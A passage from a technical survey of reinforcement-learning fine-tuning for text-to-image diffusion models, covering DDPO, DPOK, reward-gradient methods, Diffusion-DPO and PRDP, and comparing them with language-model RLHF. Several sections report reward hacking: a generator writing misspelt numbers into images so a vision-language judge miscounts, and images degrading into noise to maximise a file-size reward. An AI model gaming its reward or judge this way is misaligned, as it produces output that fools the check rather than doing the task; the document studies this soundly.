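A real latent is much bigger. For a 512 × 512 image, Stable Diffusion's grid is 64 × 64 with four numbers per cell, or 16,384 numbers. The density of the whole step is the product of the densities of its entries, so their log ratios add up. If the centre of every entry moves by 0.02, as above, each entry adds 0.02 to the KL divergence of the step, for a total of about 328. For draws from the old model, the log ratio averages −328 with a standard deviation of about 26, so the importance ratio of a typical sample is effectively zero. Old samples are therefore useless for estimating how the new model behaves, even though each entry has shifted by only a fifth of a standard deviation, which is too small to notice in any one entry.

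This explains why the usual clipping range is unsuitable here. Black and colleagues needed a far smaller one than in standard reinforcement learning tasks and used 0.0001, which clips ρ to between 0.9999 and 1.0001. Fan and colleagues used the same value. If a program adds the log-probabilities of all 16,384 entries, as the formula requires, clipping starts once the centres have moved by about a millionth of σ. Many programs average them instead, and clipping then starts at about a hundredth of σ. Clip ranges from two implementations therefore can't be compared directly unless both add the log-probabilities or both average them.

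### Small files, large files and pretty animals

Black and colleagues tested DDPO on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with four rewards, two of which depend only on file size. The program saves each 512 × 512 image as a JPEG and uses its size in kilobytes as the reward for the incompressibility task, or the negative of that size for the compressibility task. File size is a good test because captions almost never mention it, so users can't control it through the prompt.

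Each prompt for these tasks named one of the 398 animals in ImageNet. The model made files smaller by removing the background and smoothing the animal, and made them bigger by adding sharp edges and fine-grained noise, which JPEG encodes poorly.

The aesthetic task used the LAION predictor and 45 common animals. On all three tasks, DDPO reached higher rewards than RWR for the same number of scored images. DDPO_IS did slightly better than DDPO_SF, probably because it made more updates. RWR trained on 10,000 images per round, so its samples were staler. To test whether this explained the gap, Black and colleagues split the same number of images into more rounds. More rounds helped up to a point and then hurt, and RWR did not catch up with DDPO at any setting.

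They also compared DDPO with universal guidance, which leaves the model unchanged and uses the scorer's gradient to steer each image during sampling. For the prompt "wolf", the average aesthetic score was 5.95 for the original model, 6.14 with universal guidance and 6.63 after DDPO training on 20,000 scored images. Universal guidance took almost two minutes per image, against four seconds for the fine-tuned model. The scores are averages of 50 images for one prompt, so they are weak evidence of how large the gap is in general.

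DDPO's aesthetic results were later corrected. The first version of the paper reported that DDPO turned naturalistic animals into stylised line drawings, and Black's post concluded that the LAION predictor rates black-and-white line drawings as more aesthetic. In a footnote to the post, Black conceded that the scorer was "not exactly… correct" and pointed to a problem involving Google's TPU chips, number formats and the CLIP image encoder. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), which introduced the DRaFT method, Clark, Vicol and colleagues state that the original DDPO aesthetic results came from a buggy implementation. Black reran the experiment for them, and the corrected version reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 scored images. The current version of the DDPO paper refers to artistic drawings instead of line drawings.

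DDPO efficiently maximised the reward it was given, but that reward was wrong, and the reward curve could not have exposed the error. The images seemed to show what kind of picture the predictor scored highly, and for a while DDPO's developers interpreted them that way.

### A vision-language model as the judge

The remaining reward measured how well an image matched its prompt, without human labels. Black and colleagues gave each image to LLaVA, an open vision-language model, with the question "what is happening in this image?" They then compared LLaVA's answer with the prompt using the recall variant of BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. Recall measures how much of the prompt the answer covers, so an image that leaves out an object in the prompt scores lower.

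The prompts paired the 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. The original model did poorly on these prompts and never produced "a dolphin riding a bike". A prompt that always fails gives a policy gradient no signal to learn from. Results for that prompt still improved, because the model trained on all the prompts together and what it learned from easier animals carried over. Scores rose during training and the sample images became visibly more faithful to their prompts. The score curves are hard to interpret, because small changes in BERTScore can reflect large changes in relevance.

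Nearly all of the images also drifted towards a cartoon style, which nobody had asked for. Black and colleagues guess that pictures of animals doing human things are mostly cartoons in the original training data, so a bear playing chess may be easiest for the model to generate in that style. Their other guess is that LLaVA recognises the content of plain cartoons more easily, which would make the style a side effect of LLaVA's limits as a judge. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, though training on the same prompts with a different vision-language model as the judge might have helped.

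The effects of fine-tuning extended well beyond the training prompts. The aesthetic model scored almost as well on 38 new animals as on the 45 it had trained on, and it improved less on 50 everyday objects such as toasters and chairs. The alignment model produced a capybara washing dishes and a duck taking an exam, although neither pairing had appeared in training and taking an exam was a new activity. The evidence for new activities consists of sample images. Such transfer is useful when the reward is right, but a style that a scorer happens to favour spreads to new subjects in the same way.

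### Where the images fell apart

An appendix to the DDPO paper shows that when training on the incompressibility task went on too long, the animals in the images dissolved into noise. JPEG compresses noise worst, so the model had found the true optimum of the reward, but the reward measured something nobody wanted. Black reports in his blog post that the model eventually destroyed all meaningful content in every task.

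The counting experiment failed in a different way. When prompts asked for a number of animals, the model learned to write the number into the picture. One image shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA read the garbled lettering and described the picture as containing the number in the prompt. Researchers call this a typographic attack. People had earlier used such attacks deliberately, for instance by sticking a written label on an object to mislead a classifier, but here the model found one by trial and error, guided only by a score. It is perhaps the earliest clear case of reward hacking in a text-to-image model, and it depended on both the generator's poor counting and LLaVA's reliance on text in the image.

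Black and colleagues did not try to prevent this deterioration. They inspected the images by eye and showed samples from the last checkpoint before each model started to get worse. Their pictures are therefore the best that each run produced, and do not show what the model would produce if training continued.

DDPO spread quickly. Black released a version that needs less than 10 GB of GPU memory, and within a year other researchers were using DDPO to test reward models. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024), for example, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v2.1 with both RWR and DDPO to compare the images that result from different reward models.

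### DPOK and the price of drifting

Fan and colleagues had seen the oversaturated images that weighted training produced, and they built the remedy into the objective. They wanted to charge the model for the KL divergence between its finished images and those of the reference model. That divergence involves the same impossible integral as before, so they replaced it with an upper bound:

KL(p_θ(x_0 | c) ‖ p_ref(x_0 | c)) ≤ Σ_t E[KL(p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ‖ p_ref(x_{t−1} | x_t, c))]

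where each E averages over latents x_t that the current model produces. The proof has two parts. Throwing away information can never make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the divergence between finished images is at most the divergence between whole trajectories. Both models start from the same noise and proceed one step at a time, so the divergence between trajectories splits into one term per step. Each term is the squared distance between two Gaussian centres, divided by 2σ_t², and costs only one extra run of the frozen reference network.

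In the one-number example, a step that moved from 0.50 to 0.52 added 0.02 to the bound. If all 50 steps moved by that much, the bound would be 1. The true divergence between the finished images could be far smaller, because the bound also counts changes in the path taken to reach them. It would be above zero even if the model reached exactly the same images by different paths.

Training then maximises

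α·E[r(x_0, c)] − β·Σ_t E[KL(p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ‖ p_ref(x_{t−1} | x_t, c))]

with α = 10 and β = 0.01 in the main experiments. DPOK does not follow the full gradient of this objective. The weights affect the penalty in two ways. They set how far the model departs from the reference at a given latent x_t, and through the earlier steps they also determine which latents the model reaches. By the product rule, the gradient of the penalty has a term for each:

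Σ_t E[∇KL_t] + Σ_t E[KL_t · Σ_{t′>t} ∇log p_θ(x_{t′−1} | x_{t′}, c)]

KL_t is the divergence at step t, and the steps with t′ > t are the noisier ones that come before it. DPOK keeps the left-hand sum and drops the other, which would penalize each step for divergence at later steps. So the method corrects a step that deviates, but it doesn't discourage an early step from leading to large deviations later. Fan and colleagues left the term out to save computation and report that training worked well without it.

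### Results against supervised fine-tuning

The main DPOK experiment fine-tuned a separate copy of Stable Diffusion v1.5 for each of four prompts, which described a green rabbit, a cat and a dog, four wolves in a park, and a dog on the moon. ImageReward, the preference model trained on ranked images, supplied the reward. The supervised baseline trained on 20,000 images from the original model, weighted by reward, and DPOK generated the same number during training. Fan and colleagues also gave the baseline a KL-based penalty, so that any advantage for DPOK would not be due merely to having one.

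DPOK reached a higher ImageReward score than supervised training on all four prompts. Supervised training also produced lower aesthetic scores than DPOK, in some cases lower than the original model's, and its pictures were often oversaturated. Eight people compared sets of four images from the two methods, drawn from 160 images per model, and on average preferred DPOK's for both prompt match and quality.

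Reward-weighted supervised training uses images from the original model, so it imitates the best of what that model already does. If the original model almost never draws four wolves, there are few good examples to copy. DPOK scores images from the updated model, so once that model often draws three wolves, it can more easily learn to draw four. The KL penalty also works better in DPOK because it measures drift on the updated model's images, while the supervised version measures drift only on the original model's images.

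For a fifth prompt, "Four roses", the original model generated pictures related to whiskey, because a whiskey brand has that name. After fine-tuning, it generated flowers, and the average ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

Few users would train on one prompt at a time, and the gains were smaller on broader prompt sets. The ImageReward score rose from 0.22 to 0.55 on 104 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and from 0.13 to 0.58 on 183 prompts from DrawBench, a set of difficult requests. Aesthetic scores barely changed. These runs used 50,000 images and a KL weight ten times smaller than in single-prompt training. They also needed a second network that predicted the reward from the half-finished image and served as a baseline. Adding this network had raised the score for the dog on the moon from 0.86 to 1.51. Fan and colleagues list the extra training time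 and tuning as a limitation, and leave scaling to large prompt sets to later work.

### Is the KL penalty worth having?

The two papers disagree about the penalty. Fan and colleagues think it lets a model gain reward without ruining its images. When they trained on the green rabbit prompt without it, the rabbits could come out with glaring colours and unnatural shapes. With it, both the ImageReward score and the aesthetic score were high.

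Black and colleagues used no KL penalty in any experiment. They stopped training early instead, citing work on language models by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), which suggested that a KL penalty may achieve no more than early stopping. In an appendix, they trained on DPOK's four prompts with ImageReward and reported higher scores than DPOK's on both ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor, which was not used in training. However, the aesthetic score for the four-wolves prompt had begun to fall within 25,000 scored images. They call this over-optimisation significant but neither severe nor unreasonably fast.

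The appendix shows that a run without a penalty can do well on these prompts, but it doesn't show that the penalty limited DPOK's results. The DPOK numbers come from the DPOK paper, at a single point in training, and the two set-ups differ in many ways, including learning rate and batch size. Black and colleagues also trained one model on all four prompts together. If their count of scored images covers all the prompts, each prompt had only about a quarter of the 20,000 images that DPOK used for it, which would leave less opportunity to over-optimise for any one prompt.

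The rabbit experiment is also limited because it compares only finished runs. The run without the penalty may have produced a good rabbit earlier in training, before its images became garish. If so, stopping it then would have worked as well as the penalty, as Black and colleagues suspected. Stopping by eye requires a person to look at the images, whereas using a penalty means choosing β in advance. Testing whether the penalty does anything more would require comparing images from the two runs at equal reward, which neither paper did.

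## How this differs from RLHF for language models

DDPO and DPOK took most of their method from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was already standard for language models in 2023. RLHF for language models has three stages. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on prompts paired with human-written answers. Next, people rank several of the model's answers to each prompt, and developers fit a reward model to the rankings, usually with the Bradley–Terry loss. Finally, the model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a policy-gradient method such as PPO makes the better ones more probable, while a KL penalty keeps the model close to a frozen copy of itself. By Lambert's count, PPO requires four networks: the policy, the reward model, the reference model, and a value model that estimates how good each token (a word or a piece of one) was. The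 best-known early success was OpenAI's InstructGPT. According to *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (Liang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT followed instructions better than the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The table compares this recipe, for models that write one token at a time, with policy gradients for image generators.

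| | Language model | Image model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a finished output | Exact product of token probabilities | Integral over trajectories that nobody can evaluate |
| One action | One token from a fixed vocabulary | One Gaussian draw of thousands of numbers |
| KL penalty | Divergence between distributions of texts | Upper bound on the divergence between distributions of images |
| Randomness | At every token | At every step, or only in the starting noise |
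| Gradient of the reward | Stops at the choice of token | Can pass through the generator if the scorer is differentiable |
| Automatic checks | Mathematical answers, tests for code | Objects, positions and lettering, but few other visual qualities |
| Largest training cost | Generating answers | Disputed; model updates in the most detailed accounts |

### Probabilities and actions

For a prompt c and an answer y made of tokens y_1, y_2 and so on, a language model's probability is

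p_θ(y | c) = ∏_k p_θ(y_k | y_1, …, y_{k−1}, c)

A language model can compute the probability of a whole answer in one pass over the finished text. If the answer's three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.36. If an update raises only the first token's probability, to 0.6, the answer's probability becomes 0.432, and its importance ratio is 0.432/0.36 = 1.2. DDPO can compute such ratios only for single denoising steps, not for a whole image.

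Many RLHF programs for language models treat the whole answer as one action, as Lambert notes, because the product of its token probabilities is easy to compute. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, also treat the whole sampling process as one action, but they have no such likelihood to use. They generate two images from the same starting noise, with different small disturbances along the way. At every step of both trajectories, they train the model to move towards the image that scored better. They replace the importance ratio with a quantity computed from squared errors in the predicted velocity.

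The actions also differ. A language model picks one token from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, while Stable Diffusion sets all 16,384 numbers of its latent at once. That is why DDPO and DPOK clipped at 0.0001 instead of PPO's 0.2. Image methods have not settled on a standard value, however. McAllister and colleagues clip their substitute ratio at 0.03, while *JAGG* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for making this training more efficient, still gives 0.2 as the typical value.

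A Gaussian action also makes learning noisier. Rewarding a token makes that token more likely in that context, but rewarding a denoising step shifts the network's output towards all 16,384 random changes in that step, most of which probably had nothing to do with the score. McAllister and colleagues roughly estimate that close to half of the updates in step-by-step methods may work against the reward. They also saw a steady drift in style when they trained with Flow-GRPO, the 2025 method that brought GRPO to flow-matching models, and they attribute it to this noise. Language models have a milder version of the problem, since one score for a long answer rewards its irrelevant words along with the useful ones.

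A language model controls the probability of every token, so training can make it so certain of a choice that it stops trying alternatives. An image model has an advantage here, because the designer sets the width σ_t of its sampling steps and training cannot shrink it. The images can still become less varied, because the centres of the steps can all move towards similar pictures.

### Distance and randomness

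For text, the KL divergence from the reference model splits exactly into a sum over tokens:

KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref) = E[Σ_k log(p_θ(y_k | y_1, …, y_{k−1}, c) / p_ref(y_k | y_1, …, y_{k−1}, c))]

A language model can produce a given text through only one sequence of tokens, so the text's log-probability can be computed exactly. To calculate the KL penalty, a program runs the reference model over the same text and subtracts its log-probability from the fine-tuned model's. A diffusion model can reach the same image through many denoising trajectories, so image methods instead penalise the sum of the KL divergences at each denoising step, which DPOK introduced as an upper bound on the KL divergence between the two models' distributions of final images.

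A penalty weight from a language-model paper is therefore a poor guide for images, and the weights vary even between image runs. *Curriculum Group Policy Optimization* (2026), which builds on Flow-GRPO, uses 0.004 in its main set-up and 0.04 in a faster variant. McAllister and colleagues turned the penalty off in their main experiments so that it wouldn't hide differences between methods. When they tested it at 0.04, the images stayed more varied but scored lower on prompt match and human preference.

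Policy gradients also need randomness, which language models already have because they normally sample each token. One prompt can therefore give many answers, each with a known probability. The diffusion samplers in DDPO and DPOK work similarly, but researchers have to add noise to a flow-matching sampler for training.

This creates a gap between training and use. In *Curriculum Group Policy Optimization*, the model trains on groups of 24 images per prompt, made in 10 steps with added noise, but evaluation uses 40 steps. In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that replacing the native sampler with a random one may take the model outside the conditions it was built for and lower image quality. How the noise is added also matters. When McAllister and colleagues replaced only the random sampler in Flow-GRPO with their own, its score on a separate test of prompt-following rose from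 71.1 to 76.7 after 200 rounds of training. A language model can also train at one randomness setting and run at another, but its sampler doesn't have to be redesigned before training.

### Gradients and checks

A text reward model is differentiable, but its gradient can't pass back through the choice of a token. A slight change in the token probabilities usually leaves the chosen token the same, and otherwise switches it to a different one. One could feed the reward model a weighted blend of tokens instead, but that would be unlike any text it was trained on. Pixels vary continuously, so the gradient of a differentiable scorer such as ImageReward shows how changing each pixel would affect the score, and the chain rule can carry that gradient back into the generator.

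Image researchers can train with the gradient of the reward, an option that language-model researchers lack. This requires a differentiable reward, which rules out file size and the count from an object detector. Fan and colleagues chose policy gradients for DPOK partly because differentiating through the whole sampling process takes a lot of memory and can be numerically unstable. Using the gradient also doesn't guarantee better results. McAllister and colleagues replaced their gradient estimate, which uses only reward values, with the true reward gradient at the finished image. The best prompt-following score was 83.7 with the true gradient and 84.3 with the estimate. It fell to 68.8 when they also sent the gradient back through the sampling steps. These results are for one model and one reward, so they don't rule out better ways to use the gradient.

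Language model outputs are easier to check than images. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or run code against tests. *RubricRL* (2025) describes how DAPO, a variant of GRPO for language models, uses such right-or-wrong scores to select prompts. It discards prompts whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong, and trains on those of intermediate difficulty.

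Rule-based rewards exist for images too, but they cover only a small part of what people want from a picture. McAllister and colleagues note that developers often have vague goals, such as nicer composition or more expressive lighting, which nobody knows how to write as a formula. Rule-based rewards can also go wrong on the narrow tasks they do cover. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator from Black Forest Labs, to render requested lettering, using a score from text-reading software as the reward. They showed 21 people sets of four images: one from the original model, one from their own method, GDRO, and two from different stages of Flow-GRPO training. The three fine-tuned models had automatic scores of 0.87, 0.87 and 0.95.

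On text accuracy, 83 per cent of the votes were for a tie between the three fine-tuned models. On general quality, the model with the score of 0.95 won 8 per cent of the votes, and the original model won 33 per cent. There were only 20 sets, but the difference in quality votes is large. So people saw little improvement in the lettering from the last gain in the automatic score, while the pictures had become worse. Correct lettering is a small part of a good poster, whereas a correct answer is usually most of what someone wants from a mathematics problem. This difference from language models is one of degree, because code can also pass its tests without being correct.

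### Where the computing time goes

Wang and colleagues list the computation needed for sampling as the first fundamental difference between flow-matching models and language models, and report that sampling takes up most of the training time. Liu and colleagues also say that sampling images takes far more computation than sampling text. But the available timings don't support the claim that sampling takes a larger share of training time for images than for text.

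*FastGRPO* (2025) reports that, for language models, generating answers took about 6 times as long as updating the model early in training, and over 20 times as long later, when the answers had become longer. An image trajectory has a fixed number of steps, so its generation time does not grow in this way.

For images, McAllister and colleagues timed each component of Flow-GRPO on an H200 graphics processor while fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. One round covers 864 images with 40 steps each. Their counts imply about 456 seconds of sampling, or 29 per cent of the total, along with 1,048 seconds of updates and 56 seconds of decoding and scoring. These figures leave out guidance. If guidance ran the network twice per step during sampling alone, sampling's share would rise to 45 per cent. The figures also assume perfectly efficient software, which would take 1,560 seconds per round.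 The official Flow-GRPO code took 2,737 seconds, and sampling's share would be higher if most of the extra time went into sampling.

A language model generates tokens one after another, but during the update it can process all the tokens of a finished sample in parallel. A diffusion model needs a separate forward and backward pass for every denoising step it trains on, so using more steps increases the compute needed for both sampling and updates. Ding and colleagues say the backward passes take the largest share of the compute. Their method approximates the gradients of four neighbouring steps with two backward passes instead of four.

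Even in models that work by denoising, generating samples can take more computation than updating the model. Some language models also work by diffusion, refining a whole text over many steps, and *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) gives a formula for the computation needed to train them. Generation accounts for 84 per cent of the total when there are 256 sampling steps and eight updates, each using a single random sample to estimate the text's likelihood. The updates take relatively little computation because they don't revisit all 256 steps.

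GDRO, a method from Wang and colleagues, removes sampling from the training loop by using images made in advance. It reached a lettering score of 0.87 in 29.6 GPU-hours, compared with 59.7 for Flow-GRPO, and a score of 0.85 on GenEval's object checks in 68.4 hours, compared with 250.3. The images still have to be generated before training, and the lettering task needed about 314,000 of them, 16 for each of 19,653 prompts. GDRO's updates also take less compute, since it can train on an image at any single noise level instead of working through a trajectory. The comparison therefore shows that GDRO as a whole trains faster, but not how much of the saving came from avoiding sampling.

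### What carries over

Language models and diffusion models are both trained to maximise the KL-penalised reward from the first section. The optimum has the same form for both, because the proof holds whether x is text or an image. Wang and colleagues start their derivation for images from this objective and its solution.

Diffusion models and language models both usually receive a reward only at the end of generation. Liu and colleagues list this among the difficulties of applying GRPO to images, though language reward models also typically give one score to a complete answer. The same baselines and group averages therefore work in both settings, and in both they leave it unclear which steps contributed to the reward.

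Errors in the reward also distort the optimum in the same way for both kinds of model, whether the scorer overrates flattering text or oversaturated images. Liang and colleagues argue that the main difficulty of RLHF is building robust reward models from subjective data, rather than choosing an algorithm. DDPO's turtle images, which scored well because they contained misspelt text resembling the requested number, suggest that this applies to images too.

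Liu and colleagues state that visual reward models are more susceptible to reward hacking than those for text. This is plausible because a generator can alter thousands of pixel values in ways that affect a scorer but that a person would barely notice. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured over-optimisation in language models as a function of KL divergence from the starting model. Using their method to compare text and images would be difficult because the divergence usually reported for images is only an upper bound, and a reward point on one scorer has no fixed equivalent on another.

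## Reward gradients, preference pairs and the first large comparisons, 2023–2024

DDPO and DPOK treat the scorer as a black box that takes an image and returns a number. In 2023 other researchers tried two alternatives to policy gradients. One passes the scorer's gradient back into the generator, and the other drops the scorer and trains on pairs of images that people have already compared. In early 2024 two groups ran policy gradients on 100,000 prompts or more and reached opposite conclusions about whether the method works at that scale.

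### Through the scorer and back into the generator

With a deterministic sampler, a finished image depends only on the prompt, the starting noise and the weights, so the chain rule carries a differentiable scorer's gradient all the way back to the weights:

∇_θ r(x_0, c) = (∂r/∂x_0)·(∂x_0/∂θ)

A 512 × 512 colour image consists of 786,432 numbers. A policy gradient method uses a single reward score for the whole image, while the reward gradient ∂r/∂x_0 contains a partial derivative for each of those numbers.

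The difficulty is memory. To apply the chain rule, a program has to keep the output of every layer until the backward pass reaches it, and 50 denoising steps mean 50 passes through a large network. ReFL (reward feedback learning), which Xu and colleagues introduced along with ImageReward, avoids this by differentiating only one step. It runs the sampler without storing anything until a randomly chosen late step t, then jumps straight to an estimate of the clean image:

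x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t)·ε_θ(x_t, t, c)) / √ᾱ_t

The reward model scores x̂_0, the predicted clean image, and the gradient is backpropagated through that one-step prediction. The prediction has to start from a late denoising step because predicting from a very noisy latent produces a blurry image, unlike those the reward model was trained on.

DRaFT, from Clark and colleagues, differentiates through the whole chain and saves memory in two ways. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix W and trains only a small correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and an inner dimension of 8, this leaves 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. Gradient checkpointing stores only the latent at the start of each step and recomputes the rest during the backward pass, which slows training. AlignProp, which Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues published at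 about the same time, uses both techniques and stops the backward pass after a random number of steps.

Clark and colleagues made it possible to backpropagate through all 50 sampling steps, but found that backpropagating through only the last few worked better. They trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 on HPS v2 and measured the same score on separate prompts. The average score was 0.270 for the original model, 0.303 after training through all 50 steps, 0.343 through the last ten, 0.350 through the last five, and 0.347 through the last one alone. ReFL reached 0.343.

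The reason seems to be that the full gradient explodes. The chain rule multiplies one factor per step, so if each step enlarges a small change by 10 per cent, 50 steps enlarge it by a factor of about 117. Clark and colleagues measured gradients that grew with the number of steps. Capping the gradients' size very tightly helped the 50-step version a lot but made no difference to the one-step version.

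The one-step gradient is almost orthogonal to a gradient taken through more than 30 steps, so it does not approximate the longer gradient. Training with the one-step gradient still works, and it changes more than the final details of an image because the sampler uses the same weights at every step. When Clark and colleagues used the trained weights only at the end of sampling, the images changed substantially only if those weights ran for at least 10 to 20 steps.

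Another variant, DRaFT-LV, adds a little noise to the finished image twice, denoises it each time, and sums the resulting gradients. It learned about twice as fast as the one-step version for about 10 per cent more computation. Comparing sample efficiency on the LAION aesthetic score, Clark and colleagues report a speed more than 200 times that of DDPO. A complete DRaFT run on the same 45 animals took an hour and a half on four TPU chips and used about 8,000 images, against 50,000 for the corrected DDPO run.

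Reward-gradient methods can also work with some non-differentiable rewards by using differentiable substitutes. Clark and colleagues rewrote JPEG compression in differentiable code and rewarded images that changed little when compressed and decompressed. For object detection, they added up a detector's confidence scores instead of counting boxes. But researchers have to build each substitute, and it doesn't exactly match the original reward. For example, an image can change little under compression at a fixed ratio without producing the smallest file.

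### Learning from pairs without a scorer

A language-model method from 2023, direct preference optimisation (DPO), dispenses with the reward model. Wallace, Dang and colleagues (2023) adapted it in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, and people call the result Diffusion-DPO. The derivation starts from the optimum of the KL-penalised objective in the first section. Write τ for a whole trajectory and apply the formula to trajectories:

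p*(τ | c) = p_ref(τ | c)·exp(r(x_0, c)/β) / Z(c)

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x_0, c) = β·log(p*(τ | c)/p_ref(τ | c)) + β·log Z(c)

So any model that is optimal for some reward also reveals that reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and the unknown Z(c) cancels. Let S(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and let w mark the image that the person chose and l the one they rejected. Training then minimises

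−log S(β·log(p_θ(τ_w | c)/p_ref(τ_w | c)) − β·log(p_θ(τ_l | c)/p_ref(τ_l | c)))

*Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Sun, Xia and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this loss so that other f-divergences can replace the KL divergence.

Bounds enter at two points. The objective penalises divergence between trajectories, the same upper bound that DPOK used. Then there is the data. A preference dataset contains finished images, with no record of how a sampler reached them, so the log ratios have to be averaged over all the trajectories that could have led to each image. Wallace and colleagues approximate those trajectories by adding noise to the image, as in ordinary diffusion training. They also move the average outside the function −log S. Since that function is convex, the result is an upper bound on the loss (Jensen's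 inequality), and it needs only one random noise level at a time. The log ratios become differences between denoising errors:

D(x) = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖² − ‖ε − ε_ref(x_t, t, c)‖²

L = −E[log S(−k·(D(x_w) − D(x_l)))]

where k collects β, the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. At the start D is zero for both images and the loss is 0.69. With k = 1,000, suppose the model's error falls by 0.001 on the chosen image and rises by 0.001 on the rejected one. The loss drops to 0.13. It drops by exactly as much if the error rises by 0.001 on the chosen image and by 0.003 on the rejected one, so the model can satisfy this loss while getting worse at both.

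Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL, Stability AI's large model of 2023, on about 850,000 preference pairs from Pick-a-Pic, without generating any images during training. People preferred the fine-tuned model's images to those of the original SDXL in about 70 per cent of comparisons on one set of prompts and 65 per cent on another.

D3PO, from Yang, Tao and colleagues, applies the same idea to individual denoising steps. The current model generates two images for a prompt, a person picks one, and training treats each denoising step behind the chosen image as better than the matching step behind the other. Because the steps come from the model's own sampler, D3PO can compute their exact probabilities without re-noising the images, but people have to keep judging new images.

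### The starting noise

Under the formula for p*(τ | c), starting noises must become more common if they tend to lead to good images, but every sampler draws its starting noise from the same fixed Gaussian.

Suppose there are only two starting noises, equally likely. From noise A the reference model makes a good image 90 per cent of the time, and from noise B, 10 per cent, so half of its images are good. Let exp(r/β) be 9 for a good image and 1 for a bad one. By the formula, 90 per cent of the tuned model's images should be good. But for each noise it can at best multiply the odds of a good image by 9, which gives 99 per cent from A and 50 per cent from B, or about 74 per cent overall.

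Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) identified this bias in *Adjoint Matching*. They treat fine-tuning as stochastic optimal control, the mathematics of steering a random process with small pushes that are penalised more the harder they are. The process here is the reference sampler, the pushes are the changes that fine-tuning makes to each step, and the penalty is the KL term. The remedy is to add enough noise early in sampling that the finished image no longer depends on the starting noise. In the example, both starting noises would then lead to good images half of the time, and multiplying the odds by 9 would give 90 per cent from each. For the straight-line flow in the first section, the required variance per unit of time is 2t/(1 − t), which is enormous at the noise end and falls to zero at the image. The ordinary DDPM sampler already has this property, so the bias matters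 mostly for flow-matching models and other samplers that add little noise. The extra noise is necessary only during training.

Adjoint Matching also changes how the reward gradient reaches the weights. It generates a trajectory, takes the gradient of the reward at the finished image, and carries it backwards through the frozen reference model. This gives a target correction for every step, which the network being trained learns to match by squared error, so no gradient has to pass through 50 copies of that network. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues report more realistic images, better prompt-following and more variety than with earlier gradient methods. The method needs a differentiable reward. Reinforce Adjoint Matching later built on it.

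### From 45 prompts to a million

DDPO had worked on a few hundred simple prompts. In *PRDP*, Deng, Wang and colleagues tested it on both small and large prompt sets. On 45 prompts of the form "A painting of a snake", it raised the average HPS v2 score of Stable Diffusion v1.4 from 0.286 to 0.340. On more than 100,000 prompts it failed, producing some images that were irrelevant to the prompt and others that were plain noise. Across two scorers and six sets of prompts, the fine-tuned model scored below the original in 10 of 12 comparisons.

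Their alternative, proximal reward difference prediction, turns the DPO algebra into a regression. It generates two images a and b for a prompt, scores both, and minimises

(log(p_θ(τ_a | c)/p_ref(τ_a | c)) − log(p_θ(τ_b | c)/p_ref(τ_b | c)) − (r_a − r_b)/β)²

with PPO-style clipping, without which training soon produced noise. Any scorer will do, differentiable or not. PRDP slightly outscored DDPO on the 45 prompts. On the large set it raised HPS v2 from 0.269 to 0.318, and it improved on the original model in every comparison.

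PRDP also gives some idea of what is lost by training only on a fixed set of images. Deng and colleagues ran the method once on 51,200 images from the original model and once on the same number from the model as it improved. The second run matched the final score of the first after about a tenth of its training, and then kept improving. The comparison used only 45 prompts, but it is relevant to Diffusion-DPO, which also relies on a fixed dataset.

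Deng and colleagues blame DDPO's failure on the high variance of policy gradients. But Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, had already trained Stable Diffusion v2 with policy gradients on 1.5 million prompts from DiffusionDB. Raters preferred the fine-tuned model to the original 80.3 per cent of the time.

The baseline probably explains part of the contradiction. DDPO compares each image's reward with a running average for its prompt. In the large PRDP experiment, each of 1,000 rounds used 64 prompts with eight images each, for a total of 64,000 draws from more than 100,000 prompts. Most prompts came up once or never, so a running average had almost no data. Zhang and colleagues saw that this baseline was impractical and instead compared each image with the average of its whole batch of 2,048. That average is stable, but it is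 unfair to hard prompts, because even a good image for one may score below it.

They also used four times as many images per round and mixed in ordinary denoising training on 12 million captioned web images. Without this extra training, the images became grainy and less realistic. They did not test each change separately, so it is unclear which one kept training stable. But their result shows that policy gradients can handle large prompt sets, contrary to the broad reading of the PRDP experiment.

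Zhang and colleagues also used rewards that the other methods handle poorly or not at all. For skin tone, they generated 16 portraits per prompt and had a classifier sort them into four categories, with the highest reward for four portraits in each. This reward applies to the whole set, so it can't be expressed as a score for one portrait or a preference between two. It also has no useful gradient because it is based on counts. On prompts naming occupations, the distance from an even split fell from 0.556 to 0.453. Training on ImageReward alone had increased the distance from 0.567 to 0.659 on a wider test.

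A single model trained on human preference, skin tone and object detection together improved on all three. Zhang and colleagues say that it kept over 80 per cent of the performance of the three specialised models, but that figure compares raw scores. The single model achieved 84 per cent of the specialised models' improvement over the original model for preference, 77 per cent for skin tone and 66 per cent for object detection.

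### Do reward gradients invite more hacking?

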